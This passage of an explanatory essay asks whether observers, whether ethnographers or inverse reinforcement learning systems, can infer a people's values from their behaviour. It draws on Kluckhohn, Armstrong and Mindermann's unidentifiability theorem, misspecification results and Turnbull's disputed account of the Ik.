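# Can an observer reliably infer a people's values from watching them?

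## What does it mean to infer a people's values by watching them?

Ethnography is the study of a group of people through long fieldwork among them, and the word also refers to the written account of that study. Value learning is artificial intelligence research on building systems that infer what people value from evidence, so that programmers don't have to write the values in by hand. The two fields developed separately and still have little contact, but they share a central step, in which an observer records what people do and infers from the record what those people consider worth having or doing.

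For about a century, anthropologists have inferred the values of whole peoples by watching them, and later observers have contradicted some of their best-known accounts. AI researchers have inferred values from behavior since around 2000, using a good deal of mathematics and mostly working on a smaller scale, such as one driver's route or the way one demonstrator handles a robot arm. The anthropologists' successes and failures are probably the closest we have to a test of whether an AI system could learn a society's values by watching it.

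### A basket of yams

In 1951 the American anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined a value as a conception of the desirable that influences which of the available courses of action people choose. Many social scientists still use this definition. An individual or a group can hold a value without ever having put it into words. The desirable is what people think it right or fitting to want, rather than whatever they happen to want, and they tend to blame themselves, or expect blame from others, when they fall short of it. In Kluckhohn's example, a man who says only that he likes spinach better than broccoli is reporting a preference, but if he defends the spinach by its vitamins and minerals, he has started talking about a value.

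An observer cannot see values and must infer them from what people do and say, much as a physicist infers heat from a thermometer. As a check, Kluckhohn required that the person who supposedly holds a value be able to understand the observer's wording of it and agree or disagree.

Suppose an observer in a farming village sees a woman carry a basket of yams to a neighbour's house and leave it there. The woman may believe that anyone with a full store ought to feed a household with an empty one. That would be a value, and she would think less of herself if she kept the yams. But she may only be following a norm, a shared rule about what people should do, which they can obey without valuing it. Perhaps early harvesters in her village give to the houses on either side, villagers punish anyone who doesn't with gossip, and she privately thinks the rule rewards the lazy. She may just have a preference,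 because she is fond of this neighbour or sick of yams, and see no need to defend it. Or she may be acting out of habit, leaving a basket at that door on the way to the gardens because her mother did, without ever having thought about why.

The basket looks the same in every case, but the differences show when something changes. If the two women quarrel, a gift given out of fondness stops, while one given for fear of gossip continues, perhaps with worse yams. If the village drops the rule, the woman who resented it keeps her harvest and the woman who believed in feeding her neighbours goes on giving. An observer who stays for one good season, with no quarrels, sees none of this. Real gifts also mix motives, some of which are hard for an outsider to guess. In *Anthropology for AI* (2025), Schmer-Galunder, an anthropologist at the University of Florida, points out that gifts establish bonds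 and obligations between people, which a system could miss if it took the gift for only a symbol. The yams might be part of a long history of gifts and obligations between two households.

A mistaken inference has consequences once somebody acts on it. A helper who thinks the woman is generous will help her give more. One who thinks she is following a rule she resents may try to free her from it, and one who thinks she has a surplus may find her a buyer. If she gives out of conviction, offering her a buyer could well insult her.

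### What an ethnographer does

Ethnographers deal with this problem mainly by staying with the group for a long time. *Doing Fieldwork*, a textbook chapter by Martínez, Brellas and Nelson, puts the usual stay at a few months to a few years; *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) puts it at one to three years. Ethnographers take part in the group's daily life while recording it, a technique called participant observation. They keep field notebooks, write up conversations and formal interviews, and collect letters, photographs and public records. Members of the group, called informants, do much of the explaining.

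The method replaced a much weaker one. In Martínez and colleagues' account, the Scottish scholar James Frazer sent questionnaires to missionaries and colonists and drew conclusions about all human belief from their replies, without spending time among the people he wrote about. A missionary's recent converts had strong reason not to mention their older practices. Bronisław Malinowski, who worked in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea during the First World War, instead learned the local language, lived among the islanders and joined in the kula, an exchange of armbands and other ornaments that involved dangerous sea voyages and years of planning. He concluded that the exchange was central to Trobriand life, which would have been hard to infer from the ornaments' price.

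Ethnographies usually contain both emic explanations, which use terms that make sense to the people themselves, and etic ones, which use the observer's terms, drawn from history, economics or anthropological theory. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz wanted ethnographers to write what he called thick description, which describes an act together with its context and its meaning for those involved. He took the phrase from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who observed that a twitch of the eyelid, a wink and a parody of a wink are the same movement. Geertz's best-known case was the Balinese cockfight, where men bet more than anyone considering only money would risk. He interpreted the bets as a matter of allegiance and face.

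Geertz watched particular men at particular cockfights and published a conclusion about the Balinese as a people, which is a large claim to base on fieldwork. It covers what the betting meant to them as well as what they did. Readers will naturally assume that another capable observer would have reached much the same conclusion.

In *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Society, Kluckhohn (1958) argued that investigators can describe values as objectively as any other cultural or psychological fact. They listen for what people say and leave unsaid, and watch what people do and don't do. To learn what people cannot or will not say, they use long interviews and projective tests, in which a person responds to ambiguous material such as an unclear picture. Kluckhohn, who had the support of a large Harvard project on values, attributed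 the remaining difficulties to inexperience. He also wanted investigators to state their own values openly so that critics could examine them along with the data.

### How a machine would do it

One argument for having machines learn human values is that people are bad at writing them down. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, but not that the family loves it, and serves it for dinner. They argue that human values are complex and often contradictory, so a list drawn up in advance will contain mistakes, which a capable machine will magnify. They think it is better to give the machine an uncertain model of what people value and let it improve the model by observing them.

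Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known proposal of this kind. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Under these principles, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

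The main technical tool is inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that search for the goals that would explain observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives each situation or action a numerical score, and a program finds behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists had been solving nearly the same problem under another name, with closely related equations.

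1. Record behaviour. Each entry in the record pairs a situation, *s*, with the action, *a*, that the person took in it.

2. Assume a model of how people choose. Researchers in this field often call it the planner: the rule, with all its biases and mistakes, by which someone turns wants into actions. A common choice is a person who usually, though not always, takes the more rewarding option. Write *Q(s, a)* for the total reward the person can expect from taking action *a* now and choosing by the same rule afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The probability of each action is then

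   P(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q(s, a)*/σ) ÷ Σ exp(*Q(s, a′)*/σ),

   where the sum runs over every available action *a′*, and σ sets how erratic the person is. With σ near zero the person almost always picks the best option. If real people choose by some other rule, the researcher has a case of misspecification, and the error carries through to everything that follows.

3. Search for the reward function. The program begins with a guess, computes how someone with those rewards would behave under the assumed planner, compares the result with the record, adjusts the guess and repeats. In one standard version the researcher lists features that might matter (for a journey: distance, traffic, hills), and the program changes the weight on each until the simulated traveller's totals match the real one's.

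4. Act on the result. The system uses the inferred rewards to choose its own actions, including in situations that nobody demonstrated. A program that merely imitates people has no such guide once it leaves the situations in its record.

Suppose the observer records the woman with the yams on ten comparable days at harvest, and she gives a basket away on nine of them. With σ set to 1, the formula implies that *Q* for giving exceeds *Q* for keeping by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 units. The figure would be the same whether she was generous or afraid of gossip. To tell these motives apart, the researcher has to think of gossip and put it on the list of features. Mathematicians have proved that even with a full list, many different reward functions can fit the same record.

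The method works well on suitable problems. Rawat and Rust report that one early system, fitted to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths in trips held back for testing. A far larger system, which they believe is the largest published real-world application, was built on 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. Both systems inferred preferences in Kluckhohn's sense. Drivers trade distance against hills and scenery, but few feel they *ought* to want the flat road or would be ashamed to take the hilly one.

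### The parallel with anthropology

Sarma and Hay quote an earlier version of Russell's principles in which the machine must realise human *values* and learn them from people's choices. The later version replaces *values* with *preferences*. Perhaps he meant the same thing by both, but Kluckhohn would have objected to equating them, as some recent critics do.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for values, 90 per cent treated values as measurable, and 91 per cent did not specify which humans' values were at issue. The sample leans towards preferences because it grew out of four much-cited papers, chiefly on training models from human feedback,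 where hired raters typically pick the better of two answers. The people reading the papers also disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a paper defined values. Still, these problems are too small to explain the gap between the 82 per cent of papers that used preferences and the 9 per cent that based values on principles. Smart and colleagues add that alignment research has almost entirely overlooked anthropology, perhaps the field with the most theory and data on human values.

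Schmer-Galunder's 2025 article makes the complaint more sharply. It calls the approach "computational behaviorism", in which researchers assume they can infer values from observable behaviour and encode them as something to optimise. In *Culture in the Code* she compares technical work on alignment to anthropology in 1920, when anthropologists were confident in their methods and largely unaware of how their classifications affected the people they described. She argues that anthropologists got people wrong for a long time and developed some of their most useful concepts in response.

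She goes further, holding that values emerge through social practice and do not exist as properties that anyone could extract. If she is right, there is nothing for value learning to extract. But Kluckhohn, also an anthropologist, thought a careful investigator could describe values well from speech and conduct. Anthropologists therefore disagree among themselves, and their fieldwork is evidence in the dispute. Sarma and Hay list anthropology among the fields that work on aligning AI might bring together. They also expect a machine with more capacity than its makers to infer values with greater certainty and accuracy. That would follow if ethnographers' mistakes came from too little data or thinking time, but not if they came from assumptions behind the inference that a faster observer would share.

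### Six assumptions

Learning a people's values by watching them relies on six assumptions, whether the observer is a person or a program. The sections below test each in turn.

1. Behaviour fixes values. Given a long enough record of what the woman does, only one account of what she values will fit it.

2. Values seen in one setting hold in others. What she does with yams at harvest is a guide to what she would do with wages in a town, or with yams in a famine.

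3. Competent observers agree. Two trained people sent to the same village would bring back accounts that match on the main points. Where they don't match, the cause may be observer projection, which means reading one's own values, expectations or categories into the people observed.

4. People's testimony can fill the gaps. When an act is ambiguous the observer can ask about it, and the answer will be honest and well informed. Kluckhohn's check, in which people agree or disagree with the observer's wording, depends on this.

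5. Observation does not change people. A woman who knows that the visitor writes down every gift may start to fill the basket higher. The technical name for such a change is reactivity. Russell gives this assumption up on purpose in what he calls assistance games, where a person and a robot interact and the person may deliberately act so as to teach the robot what she wants.

6. A people shares values that an observer can find. There has to be something that "the villagers value", beyond what this woman and that man value. Katie Nelson, one of the authors of *Doing Fieldwork*, ran into trouble here within minutes of starting her first fieldwork, in an indigenous community in northeastern Brazil. She explained that she had come to study how the tribe managed land without private ownership, and used a common word for Indians. The chief's cousin told her that there were no Indians there, only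 Brazilians. Another man angrily told him that they were Indians, since they lived on an Indian reservation and the government had recognised them as a tribe. Several women joined in. Nelson eventually dropped her research plan and studied the argument.

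## Does behaviour show what someone values, even to an observer who sees all of it?

Recording even one thing a person did takes some interpretation. Geertz's 1973 essay *Thick Description* takes up Ryle's example of a twitch and a wink, and lists what makes a movement a wink. A boy who winks at a friend does it on purpose, to that person in particular, to pass on a particular message, in a code his society already has, and without the rest of the company noticing. Winking is just moving the eyelid on purpose where such a code exists, not a second act in addition to the movement.

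A photograph of the eyelid doesn't show whether it is a twitch or a wink, but longer footage would help. If the eyelid keeps moving when nobody else is in the room, it is probably a twitch. If the friend grins and changes the subject, it was probably a wink. An observer who stayed longer would also learn more about the woman with the yams. So perhaps the only problem is that observers never see enough.

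### An observer who has seen everything

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, tested that idea by imagining an observer that knows what a person would do in every possible situation, including those that never come up, and how the world responds to each action. This observer can predict the person perfectly, so it would learn nothing from watching further. They asked whether it could then work out what the person wants.

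The argument uses three objects. A policy, π, gives the person's action in each situation, so it amounts to a complete record of their behaviour. A reward function, *R*, scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. A planner, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function together explain the person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

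Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For instance, doubling all of a person's rewards changes none of her choices, but this is harmless because the order of her preferences stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 remains however many environments the observer watches her in, because it comes from not knowing how rational she is. Armstrong and Mindermann see it as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can get from what is to what ought to be without an extra premise.

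They also construct three trivial explanations that fit any behaviour. Suppose the villager gives away a basket of yams only when her store is full and her neighbour's is empty.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing: every action scores 0 | She follows her policy whatever the scores are | Nothing, since no outcome is better for her than another |
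| Greedy planner | Exactly what she does: her actual choice in each situation scores 1, anything else 0 | She takes the action with the highest immediate score | Help her do what she does already, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy planner, reversed reward | The opposite of what she does: her actual choice scores −1, anything else 0 | She takes the action with the lowest immediate score | Take the basket back when she gives one, and deliver one when she doesn't |

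All three predict her behaviour perfectly, so nothing she does could be evidence against any of them, even though nobody would believe the first or the third, and the second implies that she can never make a mistake.

Applying the same reversal to a sensible explanation produces a more troubling case. Suppose she really wants her neighbours fed, plans fairly well, and sometimes miscounts her stores. Now imagine a second woman who wants her neighbours to go hungry but whose planning always works against her own aims. She would behave exactly like the first, down to the miscounts. In symbols, Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −*p* by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

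A helper that has to act without knowing what the person values can do very badly. An adaptation of an earlier proof about faulty reward signals shows that, whatever the helper does, its result will fall short of the best possible by at least half the largest possible shortfall, as measured by some reward function that fits all the evidence.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's two authors, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish the two theories, and physicists choose general relativity because it is simpler. The choice hardly matters in practice, since both theories predict the same orbits.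 Choosing between explanations of someone's behaviour matters a great deal, because a machine that acts on the wrong account of their preferences will do different things from one that acts on the right account.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and reward function fit a person, a very short extra instruction recovers her policy by feeding the reward function into the planner. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three trivial explanations are all close to this minimum, because they need only the policy and a few more lines. For the greedy planner, those lines give a score of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, then pick the highest score. The reversed version of a sensible explanation needs only two more minus signs than the original,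 which is too small a difference to be a reliable basis for choosing between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is much longer, because it has to specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of somebody's planner would have to include the size of that effect for everything she might buy. Her policy contains the prices she would pay, but not how much of each price is bias. They support the conjecture partly by pointing out that people have argued about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for separating wants from mistakes.

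The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Somebody could design a language in which the correct explanation of the villager is the single character 0 and every other explanation runs to millions of lines. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be as large as you like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which it takes little code to apply a planner to a reward function, pick the highest score or reverse a sign. Defining "reasonable" in general is an old open problem. This leaves a gap in their argument, but it is hard to see how an observer could exploit it, since choosing a language that favours the right explanation would require already knowing that explanation.

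The paper's referees also raised doubts in their reports, which were published by NIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference. One thought that the draft relied on a strong assumption about how complicated sensible explanations are, and on a constant that might be large enough to make the result unimpressive. The authors' reply satisfied this referee about the assumption, but did not convince them that the theorem was new when taken without the simplicity argument. Another referee complained that the paper contained no experiment with people. An experiment could not affect Theorem 1, which already assumes that the observer has every possible observation. But it could provide evidence about the conjecture, which depends on how messy human biases are.

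The observer still needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply it. Readers discussing the blog post gave two examples. A man drinks coffee every morning, but perhaps he would rather not and can't wake up without it. Another man has never tried heroin, but if he did, he would act as though he wanted more, so perhaps he wants heroin now and is making a mistake by abstaining. Both explanations assume a want hidden by an error, and both fit the behaviour. Most people will find the first plausible and the second absurd, but they can't have learned that from watching the two men.

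An observer might also learn what someone values by examining how their brain reaches decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and stays in against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want the money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, having concluded from his confidence that he has a better hand. Inspecting her brain might show whether she was judging the strength of her cards or Bob's confidence, but the observer would still have to work out which part of the brain represented which, which is also a hard problem.

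### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Working systems get round Theorem 1 by assuming a planner, meaning a rule for how a person's values lead to choices. The assumed planner usually chooses perfectly, or well but with some random error. No real person chooses exactly like that, so every such system is wrong to some degree about how people choose, and its usefulness depends on how much a small error in the planner affects the values it infers.

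Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors standard methods can tolerate in their assumptions about how people choose. A method that assumes perfect choice tolerates none. If the observer only wants to know what would be best for the person, a method that assumes noisy choice works for almost any real rule of choice, as long as she has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one. If the observer wants her whole ranking of possible courses of action, the only error the method tolerates is a wrong value for σ, the number that sets how erratic she is. For the villager who gave on nine days out of ten, assuming that σ is 2 instead of 1 doubles the inferred gap between giving and keeping from 2.2 units to 4.4, but giving still ranks higher.

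Skalse and Abate found that none of the standard methods tolerated an error about how heavily the person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to. But they classed any two reward functions as either equivalent or different, without measuring how much they differed. They presumed that an observer who was nearly right about the discounting would infer nearly the right preferences.

In their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank every possible policy in the same order. They prove that if the assumed discount rate differs even slightly from the true one, no method of the usual kind can guarantee an error below 0.5. At that distance, the inferred rewards have very little to do with the real ones.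 The same is true if the observer's model of what actions lead to is even slightly wrong.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a gift of yams costs the villager 95 units this year and brings in 100 next year, when the neighbour repays her, and that she counts next year's rewards at 95 per cent of their value. The cost and the repayment cancel. She also gets half a unit of pleasure from giving, so with σ at 1 she gives about 62 per cent of the time. Now suppose an observer knows the cost and the repayment but thinks she counts next year's rewards at 96 per cent. He values the repayment at 96, which leaves her a profit of 1, so he expects her to give 73 per cent of the time. To explain why she gives less often, he has to conclude that she slightly dislikes giving, when she enjoys it. His estimate of her discounting was wrong by only one percentage point, and published estimates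 of how people discount the future differ by far more than that, as Skalse and Abate note.

An observer can misjudge what actions lead to at least as easily in an unfamiliar place. If a woman gives away yams that will rot before spring, an observer who doesn't know they will rot may think she is being generous when she is clearing out her store.

Errors in the record of someone's behaviour can similarly mislead an observer. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard noisy models, almost opposite reward functions can produce arbitrarily similar behaviour. For example, a woman who prefers giving to keeping by a hundredth of a unit gives 50.25 per cent of the time, while one with the opposite preference gives 49.75 per cent of the time. Telling them apart with any confidence would take upwards of 100,000 baskets. However, a woman so close to indifferent loses little if a helper misjudges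 her preference. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores how strong a preference is, and they accept that a less demanding one might give milder results.

All of these are worst cases. They show that nobody can guarantee a good inference from a slightly wrong model, but they don't show that the typical inference is bad. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions under consideration might remove the worst cases, so long as the true one is still included. In route planning, where a person's reasons come down to distance, traffic and hills, it probably would be. An outsider listing people's reasons for giving away food is much more likely to miss the true ones.

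### Sharing assumptions with strangers

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences agree fairly often. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people value most things for the sake of something else, so an observer who knows some of a person's values can work out many of the rest. A woman might want a flu vaccination, for example, because she wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He has never watched the cousin around scorpions, so he infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as staying healthy. Knowing someone's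 values also helps an observer interpret ambiguous acts. If a man who hates anchovies takes a tin of them from a shop shelf, he probably thought it was tuna.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine would have to observe every value separately. It doesn't answer Theorem 1, because it depends on people pursuing their ends more or less sensibly and on the observer already knowing some of those ends. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a helper should do about a man who smokes only because he believes it is harmless.

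Philosophers of language had reached a similar assumption by different reasoning, and they call it the principle of charity. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language by watching its speakers. He advised the linguist to distrust any translation that has the speakers believing obvious absurdities, because the translation is more likely to be wrong than the speakers are to believe such things. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson went further and argued that interpreters must assume that the people they interpret are mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreters' own standards, because otherwise they could not identify any belief well enough to call it mistaken.

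David Lewis came closest to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), which asks how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Two of Lewis's principles are normative assumptions, though he didn't call them that. The first is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. This limits the planner by ruling out a Karl who always works against himself. The second, Lewis's form of charity, limits the reward function. It holds that Karl should come out with roughly the beliefs and desires that the interpreter would have had after living Karl's life.

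Armstrong and Mindermann collect some of the evidence on how far such assumptions hold between strangers. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Other researchers have found that basic intuitions about what is rational differ between cultures, and they also differ within them. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, their subjects disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after the experimenters argued for one of the answers. People's reports of their own values can also change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that when an observer divides someone's behaviour into wants and mistakes, the result reflects something of the observer's own culture and personality.

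Charity therefore seems safe in the scorpion case and much less safe in the yam case. Nearly everyone wants to avoid pain and to eat, so an observer who assumes this will seldom go wrong. But peoples differ on whether a gift to a neighbour is a duty, an investment or a foolish waste, and here observers who follow Davidson's version come close to projecting their own values. Lewis's version is better because it allows for the life Karl has led, though the interpreter then needs to know what such a life would lead a person to want, and ethnographers spend years in the field trying to find that out. Agreement between observers doesn't settle the matter either. Two visitors from the same university may agree about the villager because they share a wrong assumption. Her neighbours share more of her assumptions, so they are probably better judges. A language model's interpretation would also rest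 on its own assumptions about how rational people are.

### What recent methods recover

Since 2025 several groups have built assumptions about imperfect behaviour into their methods, or have replaced the assumptions with data.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) drops the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. In the main experiments, the network learned from 1,280 simulated robot tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. In one test, the simulated arm was supposed to pick up an object and carry it to a target, but the demonstrator only reached towards the target without picking anything up. A robot trained on the rewards the network inferred from these gestures covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal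 on average, compared with 90 per cent for a robot trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the demonstrator made no progress. The network also worked with demonstrators who made consistent errors, such as one that always reached for the mirror image of the right spot.

That last demonstrator resembles the anti-greedy planner, and the labels make it possible to infer its rewards. But someone has to supply those labels, and the people or systems observed later must behave in the same way as those in the training examples. Schwarzer and colleagues could take the true rewards from their simulator, whereas a researcher labelling behaviour in a village would already have to know what some of the villagers value. Labels from one village would help with the next only if people in both turned their wants into actions in the same way.

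Other researchers still model people as planners, but with more human limits. People look only a few steps ahead, and they look further in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted a model with this kind of foresight to 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a driving game. On rounds held back for testing, the model's top prediction matched the player's action 64.7 per cent of the time in the first game and 71.8 per cent in the second, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

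The gain is substantial, but a program that copied the players without inferring any reward scored 68.9 and 79.4 per cent. A program can therefore predict what people will do without finding out what they want, so accurate predictions are only weak evidence that a method has identified what they want. Kim and colleagues found that their inferred rewards resembled those from the standard method, with correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86. This is somewhat reassuring, although the two methods share most of their components. The new method also assumes that a single reward function explains a player's choices, however far ahead the player looks.

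Sometimes people choose badly because they are still finding out what they like or how to get it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries every kind of film before discovering that she likes thrillers. If the observer assumes only that her choices will come close to the best available in the long run, it can learn which option is best for her by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. They prove that it cannot in general learn how much she prefers that option to the others, because once she has settled on thrillers, she gives no further sign of whether she finds westerns tolerable or dreadful. The observer can also learn the strength of her preferences if she keeps choosing partly at random, in proportions that reflect her current estimates of what each option is worth, and those estimates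 converge on the truth. It must also know how random her choices are.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) accept that several reward functions will fit the observed behaviour. Most existing methods pick one of these candidates more or less arbitrarily and treat it as true. Lazzati and Metelli instead propose choosing the action whose worst result across all the candidates is least bad. They also calculate how bad that result could be, so the user can see when the evidence is too weak to act on. However, the list of candidates still depends on an assumed link between reward and behaviour. Without that assumption, the list contains every possible reward function (Theorem 1), and planning for the worst case gives almost no guidance.

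Even an observer who can assume that an agent is perfectly competent may be unable to predict what it will do when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI agents rather than people. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how each works on its usual patients and always picks the one it expects to do the most good. The observer sees every decision and how well it turned out. The system then meets patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The paper gives two sets of beliefs the system might hold about how blood pressure, treatment and disease affect one another. Both fit everything the observer has seen, but they lead to opposite choices of treatment for the new patients. The observer therefore can't rule out either treatment,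 although it can rule out some options in other cases and knew from the start what this system was trying to achieve.

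## Do values read from one setting hold in another?

People can keep the same values but behave differently when their circumstances change, such as when a harvest fails or wage work replaces gardening. An observer who first arrives that year has no earlier behaviour to compare with, and may mistake what people do under pressure for what they value. Anthropology's most notorious example is the Ik, a few thousand people who live in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda.

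### The Ik in a famine

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull, already famous for a very favourable book about the Mbuti of the Ituri Forest, did fieldwork among the Ik between 1964 and 1967. In *The Mountain People* (1972) he called them "the loveless people". *Morality and the Ik*, a 1978 article in the journal *Philosophy*, summarises his account. He described people snatching food from the mouths of the old and stealing medicine from the sick. In his account, children had to feed and house themselves from about the age of three, and people found cruelty funny and disapproved of anyone who helped the needy.

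Turnbull blamed Ik culture, which he thought had adapted to chronic scarcity by making people selfish. He therefore recommended that soldiers or a similar force round up the Ik, ignoring age, sex and kinship, and settle them in groups of about ten in parts of Uganda too remote for them to find their way back. The culture and language would then die out.

Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, describe the wide influence of Colin Turnbull's book *The Mountain People*. The anthropologist Margaret Mead praised it on the dust jacket, the Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it, and Richard Dawkins used the "utter selfishness" of the Ik in *The Selfish Gene* to illustrate how much human cultures differ.

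Many of Turnbull's colleagues were appalled. The Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth criticized him in *On responsibility and humanity* (1974), which a journal printed with Turnbull's reply. Robin Fox reports in *Anthropology as it should be*, in the London Review of Books, that Barth judged the book both bad anthropology and morally reprehensible. The moral charge doesn't depend on whether the book's scenes were accurate, because Turnbull had proposed to break up a starving people based on how they behaved while starving.

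The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked among the Ik in February and March 1983, raised more specific objections in *The Mountain People: Some Notes on the Ik* (1985). He reported that Pirre, the settlement where Turnbull did most of his research, at times held more outsiders than Ik, and that some of Turnbull's informants on Ik life belonged to another group, the Diding'a. Turnbull had taken the Ik for traditional hunter-gatherers, but Heine found evidence that they had always relied heavily on farming. A lasting moral collapse would be easier to believe in if the Ik had recently lost their way of life, whereas farmers whose crops had failed might well recover with the next good harvest. Heine also thought that Turnbull had projected his own feelings onto the people he studied. The Ik whom Heine met were so unlike the ones in Turnbull's book that he sometimes felt he "was dealing with an entirely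 different people".

Heine stayed only two months and was mainly studying the language, so his impressions shouldn't carry too much weight. But the Ik had been through another famine and a cholera epidemic in 1981, so he did not see them at an especially easy time.

Turnbull's visit coincided with the drought and famine of 1965 and 1966, which killed several of the children and old people he knew. He was well aware of the famine but still attributed the selfishness he described to culture, as Townsend and two colleagues point out in the Human Generosity Project's *Setting the record straight on The Mountain People* (2020), an open letter to his publisher.

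A famine may reveal little about how much someone cares about others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman counts her neighbour's welfare at some fraction, *w*, of her own. After a good harvest, a spare basket of yams is worth 1 unit to her and 6 to a neighbour who has nothing, so she gives it away if 6*w* is greater than 1, that is, if *w* is above one sixth. In a famine, the basket is her last and is worth 6 units to either of them, so she keeps it as long as *w* is below 1. An observer who sees only the famine learns that she cares less about her neighbour than about herself, which is true of almost everybody. If the observer also sees her give a basket away after a good harvest, they can place *w* between one sixth and 1. But an observer who sees only the famine and thinks the basket is worth just 1 unit to her will conclude that *w* is below one sixth and that she is callous.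 This mistake is a form of misspecification, and watching the same famine for longer would only make the observer more confident in it.

This explains why people keep their food, but not why they laugh at someone else's pain. Townsend and colleagues attribute the laughter to exhaustion. Like the anthropologist Robert Dirks, who compared how people behave in famines around the world, they think the Ik had lost the physical capacity to cooperate. They add that there is historical evidence of people eating human flesh during the Irish famine of the 1840s, and that nobody calls Irish culture cannibalistic.

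### Fifty years later

The anthropologist Cathryn Townsend spent 2016 among the Ik and returned in 2017 and 2018. She saw households share food, water, maize beer, clothing and money from day to day, and people often gave her vegetables or game. The Ik have a saying, *tomora maráŋ*, that it is good to share. Many also believe in earth spirits, the *kíʝáwika*, who bring misfortune to people who don't share.

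These observations contradict Turnbull's account. The Ik also told Townsend that custom calls for more sharing in the hungry season than at other times, the opposite of what Turnbull's theory of scarcity would predict. But the observations don't show why the Ik share. One middle-aged man told Townsend that someone who keeps a whole granary to himself will still run out in the hungry season, and then nobody will share with him. He might value generosity, or he might see sharing as a way to make sure others help him later. Someone who gives because he fears the spirits might be following a norm.

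To compare the Ik with other peoples, Townsend used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. A player who cares only about money gives nothing. She recruited 120 adults in 18 villages, taking whoever was there and willing. Each received 2,000 Ugandan shillings, about a day's wage, as twenty coins on a clipboard, and moved some, none or all of them over to an anonymous member of the community. Thirty people played each of four versions:

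- a plain version, with no further information;
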